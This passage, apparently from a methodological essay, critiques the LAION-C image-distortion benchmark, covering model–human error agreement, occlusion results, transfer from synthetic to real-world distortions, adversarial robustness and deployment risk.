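Li and colleagues report kappas between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in their text and 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They conclude that the best models match or beat people by using different, less human-like strategies. That may well be right, but these values are weak evidence for it.

The accuracy limit matters a great deal for the best models. On Geometric Shapes, EVA-G scores 81.0% and the average person 34.3%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.22. On the checkerboard, they score 97.2% and 53.1%, so it can't exceed 0.06. EVA-G would get a low kappa on both even if it solved every image that people solved.

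Pooling the severity levels has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare each model with one list of all the human answers, which apparently mixes the levels. Suppose a person and a model both get 90% of the mild images and 10% of the severe ones right, and that their errors within each level are independent. Kappa over both levels together is 0.64, even though the only similarity between them is that severe distortions are harder for both.

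LAION-C also has no human baseline for kappa. Each tested image has only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how well two participants agree. If two people reached a kappa of only 0.4, a model that reached 0.4 with people would agree with them as well as another person does.

The 2021 comparison includes a baseline for how much people agree with one another. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on images drawn at random from the original set. The finding that people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people held up, but most differences between models did not. Each model's 95% interval overlapped with that of the next-ranked model. In Brain-Score, a popular ranking of brain-like models, any of the top ten could have been second-best on this measure.

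Even with 400 images, the confidence interval for a single kappa is about 0.2 wide. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracies near 75%, and no higher than 90%. LAION-C has about 1,900 human answers per distortion but only 380 at each severity level, so kappas for single levels would be very uncertain.

### Error patterns at different levels of difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with the pooling problem by sorting the conditions of the 2021 dataset by how hard people found them. For each distortion and strength, they compared human accuracy with accuracy on undistorted images:

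$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

The $\bar l$ terms are average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A $\Delta$ of −3 means people did three standard deviations worse on distorted images than on undistorted ones.

Xu and colleagues used a statistical clustering method to divide the conditions into four groups: nearly normal, moderately hard, very hard and hopeless. They left the hopeless group out of the model comparison because people performed at chance on it, and agreement between guesses is uninformative. LAION-C's hardest sticker images would probably belong in that group.

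People tended to fail on the same moderately hard images and often gave the same wrong answer, but their mistakes on very hard images varied more from person to person. On moderately hard images, the errors of convolutional networks such as ResNet were more like people's than those of vision transformers were. On very hard images the order reversed, which an average over all severities would hide. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, did well in both groups.

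No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. However, Xu and colleagues tested only four participants per condition and mostly older models.

The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi includes newer models, and its result is less clear. Two people had an average kappa of 0.489. Four proprietary models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, had kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 and were also more accurate than people. Because the test has only 80 silhouettes, the result is best read as a tie.

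The other 30 models that beat human accuracy stayed below the human level of 0.489. Athreya and Malladi take this as evidence that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. But the arithmetic limit applies here too, because when people average 71.9%, a model that gets more than about 89% right can't reach 0.489, whatever its strategy. Some of the 30 may therefore have fallen short because they were too accurate.

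### Why models win on nearly covered objects

The models' lead over people is most surprising on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, where most of the object is hidden. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may be using the background as a shortcut or benefiting from training on masked images, but they test neither explanation. The models may also simply be better than people at recognising objects from fragments.

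Models could plausibly use backgrounds as shortcuts, because a background is informative when there are only 16 categories. Such shortcuts probably account for the correct answers on the strongest sticker images, but those images can explain only part of the models' lead over people. EVA-G leads by an average of 24.3 points across the five levels of Stickers, or 121.5 points in total. If background cues alone took it to 25% at levels 4 and 5 while people were at chance (6.25%), those two levels would contribute 37.5 points, less than a third of the total. The rest would have to come from levels 1 to 3, where between 13% and 60% of the picture is visible and both the background and the object may help. People saw the same backgrounds, so shortcuts can explain the lead only if models use backgrounds better than people do.

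Of the 16 image classifiers, only the two EVA and two BEiT-v2 models beat the average person on Stickers. None of the other 12 scored above 24.6%. The four that beat the average person are also the only ones that learned by filling in missing patches of images, so masked-image training looks at first like a good explanation for their scores.

However, the BEiT-v2 scores are suspect. Li and colleagues report conflicting results for these two distortions, perhaps because they tested models on different versions of them. In the level-by-level results, ViT-H, which had no masked training, averages about 45% on Stickers, slightly more than the larger BEiT-v2 model's 43.8%. If both models were tested on the same version, the advantage of masked training disappears.

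The EVA models have the finest patches. At sticker level 2, about one in eight of EVA-G's patches contains only original photograph, compared with about one in 50 for ViT-L, which has a coarser grid. EVA-G may do well on Stickers because it gets more clean patches, regardless of whether it was trained to fill in missing ones.

Models did not need masked training to beat people on Geometric Shapes. Without it, ViT-H, ViT-L and both ConvNeXt models scored between 50% and 64%, while the average person scored 34.3%. Even EfficientNet-B3, a small network trained only on ImageNet, scored 37.6%.

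The best evidence that models recognise objects, rather than guess them from the scene, comes from pictures without backgrounds. GPT-4o was close to human level on the broken outlines, and most of the 45 models beat people on silhouettes. Both tasks are easier than LAION-C in one respect, because nothing misleading covers the object. Large models therefore probably recognise many partly hidden objects, but these results do not show how much of their lead on LAION-C comes from that ability.

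### An experiment to separate the explanations

The sticker program could produce several versions of each photograph, with the same stickers in the same places. In one, the object stands in front of the background from another photograph of its own category. In another, the background comes from a different category, so a dog might appear under water. Both versions have the same artificial edges around the object, so a difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background. In the last, an editing program removes the object and fills the gap with background before the stickers are added.

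The experiment also needs pairs of models that differ only in masked training. Both members of a pair would have the same architecture, training photographs and patch width. The explanations then predict different results:

| Main source of the lead | Background from another category | Object removed | Same model without masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background shortcuts | accuracy falls sharply | accuracy stays well above chance | about as accurate |
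| Masked-image training | accuracy changes little | accuracy falls to chance | clearly less accurate |
| Recognition learned in other ways | accuracy changes little | accuracy falls to chance | about as accurate |

The models in the last two rows both recognise the object and differ only in how they learned to. Running each model at two input sizes would show how much patch width contributes.

With 1,600 photographs, the experiment could detect fairly small effects. If swapping the background changes whether a model is right on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points. People may also rely on backgrounds, so they should be tested on the same versions, with each person seeing only one version of any photograph. Sticker levels 2 and 3 would suit the test best because they hide much of the object but leave enough for a model or a person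 to recognise it.

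## What the scores say about robustness in real use

A LAION-C score is the share of altered photographs that a model names correctly. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model will still work in heavy rain. The claims they might base on a score run from modest to ambitious:

1. The model handles these six distortions.
2. It handles other invented distortions.
3. It handles natural changes of camera, weather or place.
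4. It resists an attacker.
5. It is safe to deploy.

Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the claims before it. The claims aren't in a strict logical order, though, since a model could cope with any weather and still fail on mosaics.

### The six distortions themselves

Even a modest claim of general robustness is too strong for the best model, EVA-G. It scores 67.5% overall, but its scores range from 48.8% on Mosaic to 97.2% on the Luminance Checkerboard, the one distortion of the two that it can fairly be said to handle. The Mosaic average includes settings that may be unsolvable.

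The result also belongs to one set of photographs, 16 broad categories and the published settings.

### Other invented distortions

Li and colleagues compared the ranking of models on LAION-C with their ranking on ImageNet-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66. To compute this measure, one takes every pair of models and checks whether the same one is ahead on both tests. If $C$ pairs have the same order on both, $D$ pairs have opposite orders and there are no ties, then

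$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a tau of 0 means that as many pairs of models swap order as keep it. At 0.66, 83% of pairs keep their order and 17% swap. If the figure covers all 58 models in the full suite, about 280 of the 1,653 pairs swap.

That is substantial agreement, but much of it comes from pairs of models that are easy to rank. EVA-G, for example, will beat ResNet-50 on almost any test of object recognition. The overall tau is much less useful for choosing between two leading models. Both benchmarks also start from ImageNet validation photographs, so a model that classifies those photographs well has an advantage on both. And because ImageNet-C's distortions are common online, the agreement can't show how well success on one unfamiliar distortion predicts success on another.

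Researchers could do a better check with LAION-C's own scores by ranking the models on five distortions, seeing how well that ranking predicts the ranking on the sixth, and repeating this for each distortion. The published results suggest that the predictions would often be wrong about the order of the top models. Three different models lead on at least one distortion, and EVA-G leads the CLIP-trained vision transformer because of its scores on Stickers and Geometric Shapes.

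Six distortions are also a small sample. If distortions could be drawn at random from all possible ones, a model that fails on a share $q$ of them would pass six random ones with probability $(1-q)^6$, which drops to 5% only when $q$ reaches 39%. Passing all six is therefore compatible with failing on more than a third of all distortions. To lower that 39% limit to 5%, the model would have to pass 59 random distortions in a row.

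No list of all possible distortions exists, so nobody can draw a sample from one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, which is why researchers rely on standard collections. LAION-C's designers also chose its six distortions partly because they were hard, so the six don't represent invented distortions in general.

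*VLM-RobustBench* gives an idea of how much a small collection of distortions can miss. It tests vision-language models under 133 settings, counting each severity level separately. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, most mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by a point or less, but the worst setting lowered it by 26 to 34 points. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their highest severity. The smallest Qwen3-VL model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy under only five of the 133 settings (3.8%). Six settings picked at random would have a 79% chance of missing all five.

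Testing a model only on ordinary distortions such as blur and noise can miss a weakness to distracting content. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* compared Qwen2.5-VL with five versions of it that other developers had trained to reason at length. Under ordinary distortions on general question sets, one of these, OpenVLThinker, kept 84.8% of its clean accuracy, and the original model kept 84.5%. The researchers then added true but irrelevant information to 506 pictures. On these, OpenVLThinker kept 84.4% of its accuracy and the original kept 92.1%. All five reasoning versions did worse than the original on this test.

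### The dispute over natural changes

Scores on artificial distortions matter to most users only if they predict how a model will do on unaltered pictures. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020, using 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They called a shift synthetic if it came from modifying existing images, and natural if the images were unmodified.

They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on a shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points instead of five. To account for this, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models trained in the standard way. It gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above the curve:

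$$\rho(f)=\operatorname{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\operatorname{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If models that score 90% on the ordinary test typically score 80% on the shifted one, a model that scores 90% on the ordinary test and 83% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with high effective robustness on synthetic distortions also had it on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for small adversarial changes. A correlation of 0.24 means the corruption results accounted for only about 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2. Their other natural test sets gave similar results. Training on much more data helped on several natural shifts, but at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only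 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed an early version of this conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry", and compared error rates on these with error rates on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs. They also introduced DeepAugment, which creates training images by passing photographs through image-processing networks with scrambled internal workings. The table shows some of the error rates, in percent.

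| Network | Clean ImageNet | Artificial blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Across all ten networks, 41 of the 44 untied pairs have the same order on artificial and real blur (a tau of about 0.85). The network trained with both methods has the best result, and general accuracy can't explain it, because that network does slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on clean photographs. Its error rate is 7.0 points lower than ResNet-50's on real blur and 20 points lower on artificial blur, so only about a third of the improvement carried over. A benchmark's ranking can therefore mostly hold on real blur even when the gains there are much smaller.

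The same combination of methods lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. These renditions are hard to call a synthetic shift, since people made them for their own reasons.

Results on other natural changes supported the critics more. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView pictures taken in North America. An older camera raised ResNet-50's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but storefronts in France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix, the best augmentation they tested there, lowered it only to 55.4%.

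Their results on clothing are more directly relevant to LAION-C's stickers and shapes. When people or objects hid much of a garment, ResNet-50's score fell from 77.6 to 41.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on images with rectangles cut out, which imitates this kind of obstruction, raised the score only to 42.6, about the same gain as on ordinary pictures.

### What transfers and what doesn't

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs with no added blur or noise, so there is little reason to expect protection against blur and noise to help there. The models that stood out on it had an effective robustness of only about two points, and a high correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. In the later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for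 DeepAugment combined with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped on every shift.

A finding by Mintun and colleagues could explain much of this. In their experiments, training on altered images helped with a distortion when the alterations and the distortion had similar effects on a network's features, as measured by the minimal sample distance. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and varied changes of texture have something in common with paintings and embroidery, but nothing in AugMix resembles French architecture. Mintun and colleagues studied only synthetic distortions, so their result makes this explanation plausible for real data but doesn't establish it.

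Looking like a real distortion may also be too loose a standard for an artificial one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that blur can come from poor focus, from movement during the exposure or from a camera's own processing. The blur from poor focus varies with each object's distance, while processing often smooths the whole picture equally. A detector that copes with an artificial Gaussian blur may therefore still fail on a moving car. The partial transfer to real blurry photographs is consistent with this.

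By that reasoning, scores on LAION-C's distortions should help predict performance only where real pictures have similar effects. Damaged video transmission is a plausible counterpart to Glitched, and the shapes and stickers resemble clutter in front of an object. Mosaic has no obvious counterpart. Nobody has published a test of any of these pairings.

### Simulated and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares the effects of artificial distortions and real bad weather on semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities. The paper compares their results on Cityscapes images altered by ImageNet-C's 15 distortions at severity 3 with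 their results on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the correct labels overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The score is the average over the classes.

| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation across models |
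|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the 0.759 that researchers don't need to collect real images for this purpose. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark project that contains the same analysis, also argues for using artificial distortions to avoid the effort of capturing real ones. The individual rows don't support such a broad conclusion. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, while artificial frost did better. The brightness program makes pictures lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to predict performance at night.

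These correlations are also imprecise. The paper lists 26 combinations of model and backbone for Cityscapes. Treating these as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The higher correlation for frost than for fog could be due to chance.

A more basic difference is that Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, while Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy. A better segmentation model will usually do better in both artificial and real snow, even if it loses as much accuracy in snow as other models do. So the raw correlation of 0.759 doesn't contradict the adjusted figure of 0.24. The raw correlation is the relevant one for a buyer who wants the most accurate model in bad weather. But the buyer might have picked the same model from its scores in good weather, and the study doesn't report how much the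 scores on distorted images improve on that choice.

### Real cameras under controlled light

Photographs from the web or the street differ in many ways at once. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, kept the scene fixed and varied the lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a room with no outside light and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on or off, changing the sensor's sensitivity (ISO), the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

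The test half of ImageNet-ES uses three values for each camera setting, giving 27 combinations. Sensitivity varies by a factor of 64, shutter speed by 250 and the light admitted by the lens by about 10. Together, these make the brightest combination's exposure about 160,000 times that of the darkest, so some pictures lost the features needed to recognise the object. Three people checked each set of photographs against the original for consistent capture, but they did not test whether someone could name the object without seeing the original. The dataset therefore has the same problem as LAION-C's strongest stickers, even though its distortions come from a real camera.

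Baek and colleagues found that the usual digital augmentations did not cover these changes. When they added real camera variations to the training images, models improved on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Better camera settings could also raise accuracy enough for EfficientNet, a small network, to perform comparably to much larger transformers. In a real product, adjusting the camera may be cheaper than making the model robust to badly exposed pictures. The settings that suited the models did not always produce pictures people would find attractive.

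A screen emits its own light, which most objects don't. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the successor dataset ImageNet-ES-Diverse uses printed pictures instead, and its test set has 192,000 photographs across six lighting conditions. Printed pictures reflect light from the lamps as real objects do, though they are still flat.

### Video from the road

In the most recent comparison, *GRAPE-Bench* (November 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models that answer questions about video. They built two test sets, one of 10,841 artificially degraded videos and one of 572 driving videos filmed at night or in real bad weather, and tested the models on both. Each video has three multiple-choice questions.

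Some model rankings reversed between simulated and real conditions. In simulated rain, MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 answered 60.8%. In real rain, Cosmos-Reason2 led by 74.2% to 67.9%. The order of these two models also reversed for snow, night and fog. The larger Cosmos-Reason2 trailed Gemma 4 by 3.4 to 7.0 points in the four simulated conditions and led it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones.

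Such reversals are striking but not typical. The published scores allow a comparison of all 253 pairs of models, using the average over the four simulated driving conditions and the overall score on real footage. In 214 pairs the same model is ahead on both, which gives a tau of 0.69. The size of the lead makes a large difference:

| Lead on simulated driving footage | Pairs of models | Pairs that swap on real footage |
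|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 82 | 29 (35%) |
| 5 points or more | 171 | 10 (6%) |

When one model had a large lead over another on the simulated footage, it usually scored higher on the real footage too. A small lead was only weak evidence that it would. The real set has 1,716 questions, so chance alone would reverse the order of some models with close scores.

He et al. note that the two sets also differ in their scenes and questions. The real footage has no clean version, so nobody can calculate how much the rain lowered each model's accuracy. Cosmos-Reason2 may be more robust to real rain, or it may be better at answering the questions in that set.

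After training on the artificially degraded videos, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 76.7% to 81.1% on the real footage, with gains in all four conditions. Some of this gain may come from practice with the style of question. Training a copy of the model on the undegraded videos would show how much.

Two of their other training runs show that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can perform differently on real footage. On synthetic validation videos, one run reached 87.4% and the other, which used a lower learning rate, reached 87.3%. On real footage, the first scored 75.0%, below the untrained model, and the second scored 81.8%.

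### Why average accuracy doesn't bound an attacker

Unlike rain, an attacker can choose the distortion settings that most confuse a model. For a photograph $x$, let $a(x)$ be the share of a distortion's possible settings under which the model answers correctly. A test with random settings estimates the average of $a(x)$ over all photographs. An attacker who can use any setting needs only one that makes the model fail, so accuracy under attack is the share of photographs with $a(x)=1$.

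If $a(x)$ is 0.99 for every photograph, average accuracy is 99% and accuracy under attack is 0%. An attacker doesn't even need to know how the model works to exploit this. Each random try has a 1% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-0.99^{n}$$

If each random distortion has a 1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error is 63% after 100 independent tries and 95% after 300. A search that uses the model's internals finds errors far more efficiently. On ImageNet-UA, ResNet-50's accuracy was 55.2% with random distortion settings and 1.6% with optimised ones.

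A model that withstands every setting an attacker is allowed to choose also withstands random ones, so its accuracy under attack is a lower limit for its average accuracy. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) makes this point about some common corruptions. But this holds only for the changes the attacker was allowed to make. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 trained against tiny adversarial changes had an mCE of 94.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary version, and made more errors than AlexNet in artificial fog.

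LAION-C's stickers might look like a test against physical attacks, in which someone prints a pattern and places it in front of a camera. But the program picks their content and position at random, while an attacker designs the pattern $\delta$ for a particular model, usually so that it works from many positions and angles and under different lighting, which are together written as $t$:

$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{paste}(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

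Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, as in ImageNet-UA's search. The expectation averages over conditions the attacker can't control, but the attacker chooses the worst-case $\delta$. A patch 50 pixels wide would cover 5% of a LAION-C image, while the mildest sticker level covers about 40%. The patch can cause an error without hiding the object, because its pattern may push the model towards a different answer. Random stickers almost never contain such a pattern, so even a perfect score on them is no evidence that the model would resist one.

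### Safe deployment

Whether a system is safe depends on how often it meets each condition, how often it fails there and how much harm each failure does. In simplified form, the expected harm is

$$R=\sum_{c}p(c)\sum_{e}P(e\mid c)\,h(e)$$

where $p(c)$ is how often condition $c$ occurs, $P(e\mid c)$ is the probability of error $e$ in that condition and $h(e)$ is the harm it causes. LAION-C estimates error rates for conditions whose $p(c)$ is close to zero in nearly every application. It has no information about $p(c)$ or $h(e)$ and counts all errors equally. For a car, mistaking a cat for a dog matters much less than mistaking a child for a bottle.

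*GRAPE-Bench* shows how an average can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Its easiest questions concern basic judgments, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. When He and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate every question for safety relevance, the easiest averaged 73.0 out of 100 and the hardest 51.5. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model overall, scored 85.4% on real footage, compared with 83.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But Qwen led by 89.5% to 86.7% on the easiest questions, so a driver would probably prefer it despite its lower average.

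Errors do less harm when the system flags unusual pictures for review. Baek and colleagues used ImageNet-ES to test several methods for detecting out-of-distribution images. The methods clearly separated ordinary photographs from pictures of unrelated textures, but their scores for the ImageNet-ES photographs were spread over the whole range between the two. A safety check based on these scores would let through some pictures that the model gets wrong and stop others that it gets right. LAION-C reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls when it fails.

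Problems outside the model can matter just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues mention classifiers for diabetic eye disease that worked in the laboratory but did worse in Thai clinics. A new set of artificial distortions would probably not have matched how those clinics took their pictures.

### The case for artificial tests

Artificial distortions are still useful because they help researchers find out why a model failed. Natural tests make this hard because they usually change many things at once, as the comparison of simulated and real rain did. With an artificial distortion, researchers have the same photograph with and without the change and know exactly what the program did. If accuracy falls by 30 points, the distortion caused the fall. Researchers can then look for the reason by altering one part of the distortion, for example by replacing stickers with flat colours. Taori and colleagues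 themselves say that synthetic tests are a good starting point, and that attacks and corruptions deserve study whether or not they predict natural shifts.

Li and colleagues also present LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen challenges, which is a reason to make its distortions so strange. A factory camera is unlikely to produce a photographic mosaic, but over several years it may well develop a problem its designers never listed, such as a cracked lens with a label stuck to it.

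That argument is strong, but it assumes that models have some general ability to handle unfamiliar images. If they do, success on one unfamiliar distortion should predict success on another. The uneven results within LAION-C suggest that any such ability only partly explains performance. Separate skills, such as ignoring irrelevant detail or completing hidden objects, probably matter too, and unfamiliar images in future use may require a skill that none of the six distortions tests.

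### Evidence of predictive validity

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that people care about. For LAION-C, the outcome could be accuracy on photographs from real users, including the blurred, obstructed and badly lit ones. A convincing study would need several features:

- **Outcomes chosen in advance.** Researchers would name the real conditions and the expected relationships before testing any models. People would confirm the labels and whether the object is recognisable.
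- **An adjustment for ordinary accuracy.** The useful question is whether a LAION-C score improves a prediction that already uses accuracy on clean photographs and on ImageNet-C.
- **Enough models.** Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 independent models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. The 58 models in LAION-C's suite would be enough for about 0.36, but many belong to the same families, so they count for less.
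- **A test on later models.** A relationship found in today's models may disappear once developers train on similar distortions.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that raising the LAION-C score improves real performance. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under artificial brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted performance on newly collected photographs relatively well. Yet models trained on those two distortions gained no substantial effective robustness on the photographs. To test whether raising the LAION-C score helps, an experiment would have to raise it while keeping ordinary accuracy the same, then measure the effect on real pictures.

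Unforeseen problems are harder to study because nobody can collect them in advance. A company could record the LAION-C scores of several models before deployment, then keep every picture on which any of them failed or raised an alarm, along with a random sample of the rest. After a year, independent reviewers could pick out the kinds of picture nobody had planned for. Running all the models on those pictures would show whether models with higher LAION-C scores performed better on them.

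### Wording a result

Until someone does such a study, a report should describe the test and not turn the score into a general trait. "EVA-G is 67.5% robust" has no clear meaning, and "EVA-G is robust to unexpected images" goes beyond the evidence. A fair summary would be:

EVA-G chose the correct one of 16 categories 67.5% of the time on photographs altered by six artificial distortions at five strengths. Its accuracy ranged from 48.8% on Mosaic to 97.2% on the Luminance Checkerboard. The distortion settings were random or fixed rather than optimised against the model. The test did not include natural weather, different cameras or deliberate attacks.

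A comparison between two models should also give their accuracy on clean photographs and the difference between them on each distortion. An overall lead of three points shows that one model did better on this benchmark. The experience with simulated and real driving footage suggests that a reader choosing between the two should also test both on pictures from the intended application.
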